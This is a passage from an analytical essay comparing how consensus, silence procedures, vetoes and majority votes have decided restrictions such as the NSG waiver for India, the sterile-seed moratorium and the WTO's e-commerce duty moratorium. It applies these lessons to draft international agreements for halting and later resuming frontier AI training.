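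India was not a member, but it could object to any part of the text. The journalist Siddharth Varadarajan (2008) reported from Vienna, in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, that the plenary split on the Friday morning into small committees, each working on one disputed point. American diplomats passed the committees' wording to Indian officials, who accepted, changed or rejected it.

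That same day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said in a statement, "We remain committed to a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *India Gets NSG Waiver*, 2008). This was existing Indian policy, but one European diplomat told Varadarajan that the statement was the turning point. It gave doubtful governments a commitment they could cite. Ireland and several others replied that a declaration was no substitute for an explicit condition.

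### The last night in Vienna

The negotiators froze the text shortly before 11:30 p.m. on Friday, according to Varadarajan's *NSG lifts sanctions on India* (2008). Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China said they could not approve it without instructions from their capitals. China had raised no specific objection. The plenary reconvened shortly before 2 a.m. to receive the text, but the four countries still did not agree.

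American and Indian leaders spent the rest of the night pressing the four governments directly. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, lobbied foreign officials by phone throughout the meeting. A senior Indian official explained the approach to Varadarajan by saying that the four would remain a problem as long as they were a group, but that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing". China gave way first and New Zealand last. After about 90 more minutes of talks on Saturday morning, the NSG adopted the exemption by consensus.

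Diplomats on the other side gave accounts similar to that of the Indian official, who had an obvious reason to admire India's diplomacy. One, from a country that had wanted stronger conditions, told Varadarajan that his government had joined the consensus "very reluctantly", after it and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Another told Reuters that nobody clapped when the NSG adopted the decision, and that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent". Each holdout faced more pressure as the others dropped out, as we would expect from the model of costly objection.

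The holdouts could also claim some concessions. Austria said it had secured a formal pledge from India to keep its non-proliferation commitments and its testing moratorium, according to China Daily's *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008). The reluctant European diplomat said other members had given assurances in committee that none of them currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that all would consider whether India was keeping its commitments before approving an export.

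Neither assurance was in the decision, so the reluctant diplomat's government and many others repeated both in national statements before the NSG adopted it. New Zealand expected that after an Indian nuclear test the exemption would "become null and void". Japan and Ireland said much the same, and Austria, Norway and Switzerland also recorded their discomfort. The diplomat pointed out that the statements were now in the NSG's internal records, where members could refer to them later.

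### What the text allowed

The adopted text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), bases the exemption on India's "commitments and actions", including its testing moratorium. But Argentina and Brazil did not want to endorse limits on enrichment technology, and they got the words "without prejudice to national positions thereon" included. Indian officials thought this phrase weakened the link between India's promises and the exemption.

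One American draft, which the blog owl-musings (2008) reproduces, would have let a government supply India only as long as it was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments. The adopted text has no such clause. Instead, the members will meet and consult if any of them thinks that circumstances require it.

Such a meeting could cut off trade with India only by consensus, so a single supplier could keep the trade going even if India had tested a bomb. Before September 2008, a single objection would have kept the ban in place. The automatic cut-off that the six governments wanted would have stopped trade without anyone's agreement. It would have been far more effective than the national statements, which recorded how individual governments read the text but did not bind France or Russia, the suppliers most likely to sell.

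The United States partly made up for this in its own law, which requires American nuclear trade with India to end after a test unless the president intervenes. Before Congress approved the agreement with India on 1 October, the Senate rejected an amendment to restate the cut-off as policy, because the bill's managers thought the point was already clear.

### What happened afterwards

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so nobody knows whether New Zealand's reading would prevail. The lack of tests is weak evidence of the exemption's effect, because India had already gone ten years without testing when the NSG granted the exemption.

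The exemption let India import uranium, which was what it most needed. Its reactors had been running at about half their capacity, largely for lack of fuel, and the imports helped raise this to about 80 per cent within five years. American and French companies gained less. By 2025 none of them had begun building a reactor in India, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

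Critics had warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads at the start of 2009 and about 180 at the start of 2025. The growth is consistent with the warning but doesn't confirm it. India would probably have built more weapons anyway, because China and Pakistan were doing so.

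The critics also feared that other countries would want the same treatment. China later supplied two more power reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, and said they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the NSG in 2004. That argument did not depend on the Indian exemption, but governments that had just made an exception for India were in a weak position to object.

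On enrichment and reprocessing, the reluctant states later got more of what they wanted than they had in Vienna. The exemption left these sensitive exports subject to the NSG's general guidelines, which members were already negotiating to tighten. The United States had persuaded others not to insist on a ban in the text exempting India, partly because they expected the new guidelines to exclude countries outside the treaty. The NSG adopted such a rule in 2011. India complained that this eroded its clean exemption, but it could not block the rule because it was not a member. It applied to join in 2016, and China has led the opposition to admitting it.

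The holdouts got one of their two conditions three years late and never got the other, the cut-off after a test. A government that gives way in return for a promise of later rules takes a considerable risk, because any member can block those rules too.

### Sterile seeds

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, received a patent on a way to engineer plants so that their seeds would not germinate. Farmers who grew such a crop would have to buy new seed every year. Campaigners named the technology "Terminator" and feared that it would make poor farmers dependent on seed companies and that pollen would carry the trait into neighbouring fields.

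In Nairobi in May 2000, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention recommended by consensus that governments not approve such seeds for field tests until there was enough scientific data to justify testing. Commercial use would also have to wait for strictly controlled assessments of the seeds' effects on ecosystems, food security, health and society. People usually call this a moratorium, but it is a recommendation, with no penalty for ignoring it.

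The recommendation has no expiry date and does not specify who decides when the data are good enough. A government that wanted to test the seeds could say that they already were. Governments that favoured the technology sought clearer permission instead. According to instructions leaked to campaigners, Canada's delegation at a scientific meeting in Bangkok in February 2005 was to press for field tests and commercial use, and to block consensus on any other text. In January 2006 a working group in Granada sent the next conference a draft that referred to assessing the risks of these seeds case by case. Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported this approach.

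Opponents saw that the case-by-case wording would let each regulator approve one product at a time, whereas under the 2000 text, governments were to refuse approval of the whole class of seeds until the evidence was in. The wording sounded harmless because many countries regulate genetically modified crops case by case.

The conference met in Curitiba, Brazil, in March 2006. Farmers' groups demonstrated inside and outside the building. Most developing countries wanted the phrase on case-by-case assessment removed, and Brazil and India had already restricted the technology in national law. The phrase's supporters gave it up in the first week. The final decision reaffirmed the 2000 recommendation and called for more research within its limits.

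The supporters could not use a veto to remove the restriction. If Canada had blocked the decision in Curitiba, as its delegates had been told to do in Bangkok, it could have stopped the conference from adopting stricter language, but the recommendation of 2000 would have remained. The opponents needed only one government to object, and dozens were willing. Objecting was also easy because the crowds and the host country supported them. The holdouts in Vienna had the same power to preserve a restriction, but they had to use it against the United States, which was not a party to the biodiversity convention.

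No company has sold sterile seeds of this kind, but that may not be due to the recommendation. Monsanto, which bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, had publicly promised in 1999 not to commercialise them. The campaign against the seeds may have achieved more by frightening companies than by persuading governments.

### Customs duties on downloads

In May 1998, WTO members declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They have never agreed on what this term covers. The United States thinks it covers content such as a film as well as the data that carry it, while Indonesia thinks it covers only the transmission. Jose (2026) writes in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that members could not enforce the moratorium through the WTO's dispute system.

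The moratorium was temporary from the start, and members had to renew it by consensus, usually at the ministerial conferences that they hold about every two years. It lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, when talks collapsed over other subjects, and members restored it both times. (Press reports that it lapsed for the first time in 2026 are mistaken.)

For years renewal was a formality, and governments with doubts did not block it. As trade moved online, some developing countries came to think they were giving up future tax revenue. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal and gave way only in the last days of the conference. The renewal included an end date for the first time, though ministers or the WTO's General Council could extend it.

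At the next conference, in Abu Dhabi in early 2024, India and South Africa again let a renewal through at the end, but on stricter terms. The moratorium would expire at the following conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The text did not mention a further extension, and its final sentence on the moratorium, quoted by Third World Network, was that it "will expire on that date".

That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in the last week of March 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted to make the moratorium permanent. Brazil and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states had each proposed extending it until the next conference. India and South Africa stopped insisting that it expire, so the argument was about how long it should last.

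According to Reuters, in BusinessWorld's *US vows to seek WTO alternatives* (2026), diplomats on the final day drafted a compromise of four years plus a one-year buffer, which would have kept the moratorium until the end of 2030. Brazil offered four years with a review halfway through, but too few members supported this. Brazil and Türkiye rejected the longer compromise, and the talks ended early on Monday 30 March without an extension.

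By then no government seems to have been asking for the moratorium to end. It ended because members could not agree on a date. An American official complained that Brazil had opposed a "near-consensus document", and a Brazilian diplomat replied that "the US wanted the sky". Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, thinks Brazil was probably frustrated by the lack of progress on agriculture. A restriction that needs periodic renewal gives each member something to bargain with, even on unrelated subjects.

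IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that the United States also bargained, accepting a work plan for WTO reform only with a moratorium of more than two years. Both failed. Most ministers were absent at the end of the conference. Cameroon had told members in September that ministers generally leave after two days, before the decisions are made, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026).

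The United States kept the compromise open until the General Council met on 6–7 May. According to the US count in USTR's *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026), 164 members supported the package and two did not, though the 164 presumably include many that said nothing. Türkiye announced at the meeting that it would no longer block the package. Brazil still opposed a four-year term, members again did not use their power to vote, and the American offer then lapsed.

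Supporters have since rebuilt part of the moratorium among themselves. Starting on 8 May, a group that soon grew to 23 members promised not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions. An overlapping group of 67 members plans to apply an agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans such duties. At the General Council of 5–6 October, the United States, which is outside that agreement, argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the meeting ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium.

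The lapse has so far had less effect than one might expect. Jose did not expect governments to start charging duties quickly, because duties on downloads are hard to collect.

### Whom silence favoured

| Decision | What needed consensus | Effect of one firm objection | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2008 | Lifting the restriction | The restriction stays | The restriction ends |
| India, after a new test | Restoring the restriction | Trade continues | The restriction returns |
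| Sterile seeds, 2006 | Loosening the restriction | The restriction stays | The restriction weakens |
| Customs duties, 2024 and 2026 | Keeping the restriction | The restriction ends | The restriction continues |

States that didn't object to a proposal helped it pass, whether it lifted a restriction or kept one. India and South Africa disliked the customs moratorium, but in 2024 they gave way and it was extended. The nuclear exemption was also adopted because Ireland and New Zealand gave way, although they disliked it.

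A lasting restriction looks safer for cautious governments because any one of them can preserve it. But its supporters must be ready to object whenever somebody proposes ending it, and in Vienna they held out for two days and a night. A restriction that expires is even weaker because its supporters must win over everyone at each renewal. In Yaoundé, 164 governments could not save one, even though the other two were also willing to extend it for a while.

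### Where the comparison with AI fails

In Vienna the governments with nuclear technology were deciding whether to share it with India, which was not a member of the group. A halt on AI training would mainly restrain its own leading members, so they would be voting on whether they themselves could resume. They would have more to gain from lifting the halt than any supplier gained from India, and they could resume without permission if they were willing to break the agreement. Even in the NSG, Russia shipped fuel to an Indian power station in 2001 although nearly all the other members said that this would break the guidelines. A closer parallel to the NSG would be an agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, because they could refuse to supply a government that wanted to train AI.

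Violations were also easier to detect. Seismic stations around the world would record an Indian nuclear test within minutes. Importers would notice a customs duty because they would have to pay it, and farmers would find out if a company sold them sterile seeds. A large data centre is visible too, but an outsider can't tell from its size or power consumption whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. If governments lifted a halt on condition that it would return after some dangerous act, they would need inspectors who could establish that the act had happened.

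Some mistakes in these cases could be corrected. The customs moratorium lapsed after Seattle, but members later extended it retrospectively, and a government that introduced duties could repeal them. Suppliers could stop selling uranium to India, though India would keep the fuel and reactors it already had. A model trained after a halt ended would be harder to withdraw, because anyone with access to its files could copy them. Restoring the halt would stop further training but would not remove the copies.

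## What draft agreements say about ending an AI halt

No agreement to halt frontier AI is in force, though several researchers have drafted one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published the fullest draft in November 2025. MIRI expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft would leave the United States and China to decide between themselves when to lift the halt.

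*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a ban on training AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Some 2025 models needed more than that; DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. States would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move to a monitored building. People could keep using existing models.

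The paper's 2026 conference version omits the treaty text, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) restates the same decision rules, so the November 2025 text seems to be the current one.

### Signatures, consensus and a veto

An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it could start. Either could refuse or demand changes. This is strict unanimity, because the run can't start if one inspector does nothing. The rule covers every member country, so a French hospital training a medium-sized model would need signatures from two foreign governments. If China recalled its inspectors during a dispute over Taiwan, all such training would stop, however safe it was.

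An Executive Council makes larger decisions, and its only members at first are the United States and China. The Council needs consensus for amendments and for what the draft calls "proactive" decisions, so the existing arrangements stay in place if the two countries cannot agree.

Article II of the draft defines 20 terms, but not "consensus". MIRI calls the Council's method "unanimous consensus", which doesn't settle whether a member has to say yes. If the United States proposed an amendment and the Chinese delegate, still waiting for instructions, said nothing, the amendment would pass under the usual definition of consensus but fail under unanimity. If the drafters borrowed the WTO's footnote, under which absent members cannot block a decision, an American delegate alone in the room could end the halt. No real Council would accept that, and one sentence in Article II would rule it out.

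The third rule lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, make exceptions for training for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exception can cover runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it stands unless a Council member vetoes it. The United States and China could therefore lift part of the halt by not vetoing an exception.

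The draft leaves unclear whether an exemption from the technical body replaces the two inspectors' signatures. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP is also above 10²², so on a literal reading it still needs both signatures even if it is exempt. Silence would then be enough to create an exception but not to start training under it. If the exception replaces the signatures, silence is enough for both.

| Decision | If the United States agrees and China stays silent |
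|---|---|
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | It does not start |
| An amendment | It passes under the usual meaning of consensus, and fails under unanimity |
| An exception granted by the technical body | It stands |
| An emergency change to a limit | It lapses after 30 days, unless silence counts as approval |

The last row is based on the Director-General's power to change a training limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. After 30 days the change needs the Council's approval. The Director-General would most obviously use this power to tighten the limit when researchers find a way to train dangerous models with less computing power. A government that preferred the looser limit would only have to withhold its approval for a month.

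### Raising the limit step by step

States could end the halt by raising the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP until it no longer stopped anyone, without repealing anything. Article IV lets the technical body modify the limits, and Article XIV lets it change definitions and methods unless a Council member vetoes the change. Only "fundamental revisions" need an amendment. Yet the commentary on Article XIV says the agreement resists short-term pressure to relax the limits because relaxing them requires consensus in the Council.

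Under the veto rule, the technical body can raise the limit, and the increase stands unless Washington or Beijing blocks it. If the Council has to approve the increase, the two governments must at least consider it, and if consensus there means unanimity, both must agree. The draft doesn't say when an adjustment becomes a fundamental revision, so the technical body might defend each of three tenfold increases as an adjustment, even though together they would multiply the limit by a thousand.

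It also gives no deadline for a veto. A company could start training the day after an increase, and a veto a month later would come too late if the model was finished by then. A short waiting period before any increase took effect would solve this.

### Why only two states decide

Scher and colleagues base their proposal on where the leading AI companies are. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A halt therefore needs both governments. They keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but expect that other powerful states may join.

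The remaining parties can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. The Council has to consider their recommendations but need not adopt them. These parties can also attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions.

Letting two governments decide when to resume is hard to reconcile with the reason for the agreement. If superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, Brazil and Kenya have as much at stake in that decision as China does. Requiring consensus between the two governments protects everyone else only while at least one of them is still worried. They also have the most to gain from resuming. If each came to suspect that the other was about to cheat, they might agree to lift the halt together, and no other party could formally object.

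Adding members would make that less likely, but each new member could also block an end to the halt to win an unrelated concession, as governments have done with the customs moratorium at the WTO. The best size for the Council depends on whether one worries more about the halt ending too early or never ending. Scher and colleagues worry more about a premature end, since they are ready for a halt that lasts decades, so it is a little surprising that they chose the smallest possible number of objectors.

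### Leaving the agreement

A government that can't get consensus to lift the halt can withdraw from the agreement, but under the November draft this would not free it from the halt. The state has to give 12 months' notice and declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it has to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the other parties may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack.

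That might hold for a small country, but if the United States announced its withdrawal, only China could do much about it. China would have to weigh going to war against accepting a resumption on terms the two countries could still negotiate. The threat of American withdrawal therefore weakens China's veto, and the threat of Chinese withdrawal weakens the American veto in the same way. Requiring consensus in the Council would matter most when neither government thought it could win a race outside the agreement.

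Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that signatories can leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The scenario assumes that the NATO members and China have signed. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long. MIRI's 12-month notice period has the opposite purpose, as it is meant to ensure that a departing state no longer has the means to race.

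### A draft with majority voting

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another draft with many of the same articles but very different decision rules. It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose two authors work at MIRI. The treaty would create a Council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. None has a veto. On matters of substance, the Council tries for consensus, but if it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting.

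Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all of them vote, six can raise the training limit, even if the United States and China vote against it. A one-day postponement gives an objector almost no time to find allies or extract a concession, whereas the Law of the Sea conference allowed up to ten days for the first postponement alone.

An exception for one kind of activity, such as medical research, needs the support of two-thirds of the Council. It would therefore be easier to raise the limit for everyone than to let a few hospitals exceed it, which looks like an oversight.

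The book's draft also reverses the effect of silence for permitted training. A planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP counts as approved if the international agency does not respond to the report of it within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, but it has to say so.

The same draft uses both unanimity and a silence procedure for amendments. Normally every party has to accept an amendment, but if the Council recommends it, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Suppose the treaty has 150 parties, 110 accept an amendment to end the halt, and 40 never reply. The amendment fails without the Council's recommendation and passes with it. As few as six governments could therefore decide whether the silence of 40 others counts as refusal or acceptance, though any of the 150 parties could still stop a recommended amendment by rejecting it in time.

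*If Anyone Builds It* describes the broad membership as suited to a world in which many governments recognise the danger, and mentions a US-China agreement as an alternative. The broad version gives other countries a real say. But the two leading AI powers would have to accept that a majority could permit or forbid training against their wishes, and they have rarely let a majority overrule them on security.

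### A condition or a date

Other proposals are meant to settle in advance when the halt should end, so that less depends on who objects. The earliest, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. A future international agency may lift the limit if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

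This condition states what must be true but not who decides whether it is. The parties promise only to negotiate about creating the agency, so they would still have to agree on how it votes. They also meet every year to review the limit, but the treaty sets no voting rule for those reviews. A separate clause bans human-level AI at any amount of computing power. The agency could lift the limit without affecting that ban, and the treaty has no article on amendments. Ending the ban would therefore fall under the general law of treaties and need the agreement of every member, since, as Finke notes, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent.

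Finke examined arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most of their provisions on ending cover states that want to leave early. Finke therefore had little precedent for a condition like Miotti's and compared several options. One is a fixed term, after which the signatories vote on whether to extend it. The end date is clear to everyone, but companies that expect the halt to lapse will prepare for that, and lobbyists will focus on the vote.

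Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, which then govern any relaxation of the halt. This allows time for research but postpones the argument over the conditions. The organisation will need a decision rule, and governments that know which conditions they want will bargain hard over that rule.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a timetable. It offers its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China in this scenario reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

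*Agreements Have a Clock* also points out that if the stock of computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier the longer a pause lasts. If the two governments had to agree on the restart and one kept objecting after 2040, each year of delay would make cheating quicker and give the other government more reason to fear cheating and leave the agreement.

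| Draft | Who can raise the limit | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes it, or the Council by consensus | 12 months, and the state gives up its large chip clusters |
| If Anyone Builds It | A majority of the Council, after 24 hours of seeking consensus | 12 months, and the state gives up its large chip clusters |
| Miotti | A future agency, given "compelling evidence" | 6 months |
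| Finke | Signatories, on conditions set by a new organisation after a fixed period | 4 months |

### Consensus among scientists

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control. This kind of consensus depends on what experts believe, so a government couldn't block it by objecting, and scientists' silence wouldn't count toward it.

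Somebody would still have to establish that a consensus existed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at everything. Most respondents evidently thought the risk was lower. Few people would call this a consensus that superintelligence is safe, but the Statement sets no threshold for consensus.

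Finke considers appointing a council of experts whose approval would trigger each relaxation of the halt. The council might estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, or judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems. Finke mainly worries that governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts, for example by caring more about unemployment, and may refuse to sign an agreement that lets the experts decide. If the experts only advise, the governments decide, which again raises the question of what counts as their consent.

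The November draft doesn't set up such a council, although its technical body can change training limits unless the United States or China vetoes the change. Finke reports that Scher and colleagues suggest "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" as a condition for lifting the halt. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and alignment methods are ways of making it do what people intend.) But this condition isn't in the amendment article, so the United States and China could lift the halt over most scientists' objections, or keep it after the scientists were satisfied.

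### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments already decide some questions about AI by consensus. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human operator. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that a majority of states favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant.

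Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, describes an all-night session that ended on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections. The conference then settled for a weaker mandate, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be binding. States have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it watered-down.

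Bot Mutiny reported a collapse. Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026) reported an agreement by 128 states despite American and Russian opposition. Both descriptions are fair, because opposition blocked the binding mandate but the conference adopted a weaker one by consensus. Presumably neither the United States nor Russia formally objected to the weaker mandate, since an objection would have prevented consensus. The figure of 128 is the number of parties to the Convention, not a count of votes in favour.

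The words "by consensus" in the new mandate may matter more than the deadline. In return for letting the talks continue, Russia and the United States can block any text that results.

### Votes in New York

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, note that in 2025 the discussion of autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York, where the General Assembly can vote. The Assembly had already adopted resolutions on these weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 a year later. In December 2025 it adopted another by 164 to 6, with the United States and Russia both voting against. The two countries could not block the resolution, but they lost little because it was only a recommendation.

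The Assembly has also moved from consensus to a vote on the same project. In August 2025 it agreed without a vote to set up a scientific panel on AI. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States opposed the list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. The panel can work without American approval because it only writes reports. A vote to keep a halt in place would have much less effect if the outvoted country owned most of the data centres.

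Consensus suited the leading military powers in Geneva because they wanted to prevent a new restriction. Once a halt on AI training was in force, the same rule would favour any government that wanted the halt to continue. The United States and China would then have good reason to reject a body in which any of 128 members could block a decision, and to insist on something like MIRI's two-member Council.

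## One proposal to end a halt under six procedures

An invented council of twenty states governs a halt on AI training that has no end date. One proposal would permit training above the limit, because a new method is supposed to keep large models under control. Fourteen states favour the proposal and three are indifferent. Two small states have run tests that worry them, but one of the fourteen supplies their chips and guarantees their defence. The last state owns a large share of the world's computing capacity and opposes the proposal. It cites safety, but the others suspect it of protecting a lead.

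The positions are the same in every row of the table, except that in the third row the supporters have won the opponent over.

| Procedure | Result | Who may train above the limit | What the record shows of the two states' doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active unanimity | Fails, with 14 yeses out of 20 | Nobody | Two of six missing yeses |
| Consensus in a meeting | Fails if the opponent objects | Nobody | Nothing |
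| Silence procedure, opponent won over | A 25% chance of passing | All twenty, if it passes | Nothing, unless one of them objects |
| Chair overrules the opponent | Passes | All twenty | Nothing |
| Constructive abstention | Passes if the opponent abstains | The fourteen, and perhaps the abstainers | Two of six abstentions |
| Reserve vote at two-thirds | Passes | All twenty | Possibly two yeses |

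### When the halt continues

Under active unanimity the proposal is six yes votes short. The opponent can wait for an offer, but a deal with it would supply only one of those votes. The three indifferent governments would still have to send instructions to vote yes. The two doubters can block without objecting, by telling their protector that their ministries are still studying the text. Because a missing yes can mean opposition, doubt or indifference, the council doesn't learn what the doubters' tests found.

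In a meeting that works by consensus, the opponent has to object each time the proposal comes up. The doubters can keep quiet and let it do the blocking, as states can at the Conference on Disarmament, according to Ebo and Prizeman. That body has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The fourteen would probably conclude that they had only one government to satisfy. They might offer it the right to host the first large training run without ever asking about anybody's tests.

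Blocking the proposal would keep the limit in place, but the danger could still grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the old limit would achieve what once took 27 times as much computation. Their draft restricts research in order to slow this trend. If research continued anyway, the council would have to lower the limit to keep the halt equally strict, and any of the fourteen could block that change under either rule.

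### A silence procedure after a deal

Suppose the fourteen persuade the opponent and the chair circulates the proposal under a silence procedure. Only the two doubters might still object. If objecting would do each of them half as much harm as the decision (*c*/*b* = 0.5), the volunteer's dilemma predicts that each keeps quiet half the time. Both keep quiet, and the proposal passes, 25 per cent of the time.

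With two doubters, the chance that both keep quiet is the square of *c*/*b*. Their protector can therefore greatly raise that chance by making objections more harmful. When *c*/*b* is 0.8, the chance is 64 per cent, and when it is 1, the proposal is certain to pass.

The timing of the deal also matters, because the doubters had relied on the opponent to object. Both sides of the deal have reason to keep it quiet until the deadline has passed. If they do, the halt ends because each doubter expected someone else to object. The chair could prevent this by announcing every withdrawn objection and restarting the period for objections.

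If the proposal passes, all twenty states will be allowed to train, and the other governments might never hear of the tests. The former opponent has its concession, but if it later regrets the deal, it will need consensus to restore the halt, and any state that has started training can object. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, it likewise accepted that restoring the restriction would require consensus.

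### A chair who overrules the opponent

If there is no deal, the chair might declare consensus over the opponent's objection. The two doubters' silence makes this much easier. In the nine conferences compared earlier, no chair overruled three or more states that had already objected out loud, and there would be three objectors if the doubters joined the opponent. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and none concerned a security restriction on a major power.

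The overruled state can put its protest on record and hold up the next session, as Russia did in the climate talks in 2013. It can also start a large training run the same day, because the decision permits everyone to train. If its worry about safety was sincere, the ruling will have pushed a cautious state into competing. It might also refuse to admit inspectors, on the ground that the council broke its own rules first. The training run and the refusal of inspectors are inferences, not precedents from the climate talks.

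### Constructive abstention

Suppose the council borrows the EU's constructive abstention, but counts the one-third limit by states alone. A third of twenty states is 6.67, so it would take seven abstentions to defeat the proposal. The proposal can pass only if the opponent chooses to abstain, since a no vote would still block it.

The doubters should find it easier to abstain than to object, because abstaining doesn't defeat their protector's proposal. They could also attach declarations describing their tests, though EU governments use theirs mainly to explain why they will not take part. If the council read the declarations before deciding, and they persuaded one of the fourteen to abstain as well, the proposal would fail with 13 votes for and none against.

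If the council measured the limit by computing capacity instead, and the opponent owned 35 per cent of the total, its abstention alone would defeat the proposal, giving it a second veto.

In a column for the World Economic Forum (2015), Bouton and colleagues recommended unanimity with constructive abstention, partly because it is simple enough for real institutions. Their argument allows for members with private interests as well as shared ones. Members with doubts can abstain to register what they know, and a member that would lose from the change can still veto it. The opponent would therefore probably veto if it wants the halt for its own advantage.

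### A reserve vote

Under a two-thirds vote the fourteen win whatever the others do. If all six vote no, the proposal still has 70 per cent. (If the rule required two-thirds of all members, fourteen would be exactly enough, and losing one supporter would be fatal.)

The doubters know this, so they have little reason to anger their protector. Like the ministers on the losing side in the Council of the EU, they may vote yes. The recorded vote could be 16 to 1 with 3 abstentions, which would look like strong agreement that the new method is safe.

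Separate votes on parts of the proposal would recover some of the lost information. According to Ebo and Prizeman, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 160 times on single paragraphs in one recent session, and put 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted to a vote. The invented council could vote separately on the sentence that calls the method safe. A member that doubts this could then abstain on that sentence and still support its protector on the proposal as a whole.

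The opponent should bargain before the vote, while the majority may still prefer compromise to a quarrel. After the vote, it can resume training like everyone else, continue the halt in its own laboratories, or leave the agreement.

### Should lifting require an express yes?

The argument for requiring a yes from every state is that passive consent can end a halt even when several states think ending it is unsafe. Under the silence procedure, the proposal could pass even though two governments had evidence against it. A roll call would make each government accept the risk explicitly, and someone in each capital would have to sign the voting instruction.

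Active unanimity also makes quiet resistance easier. A doubter that only has to delay may suffer less than one that has to object in writing. If this lowered *c*/*b* from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance that both doubters gave in would fall from 25 to 4 per cent. The 0.2 is invented, and a roll call might have the opposite effect, because if the other eighteen had all said yes, the protector would know which two governments to press.

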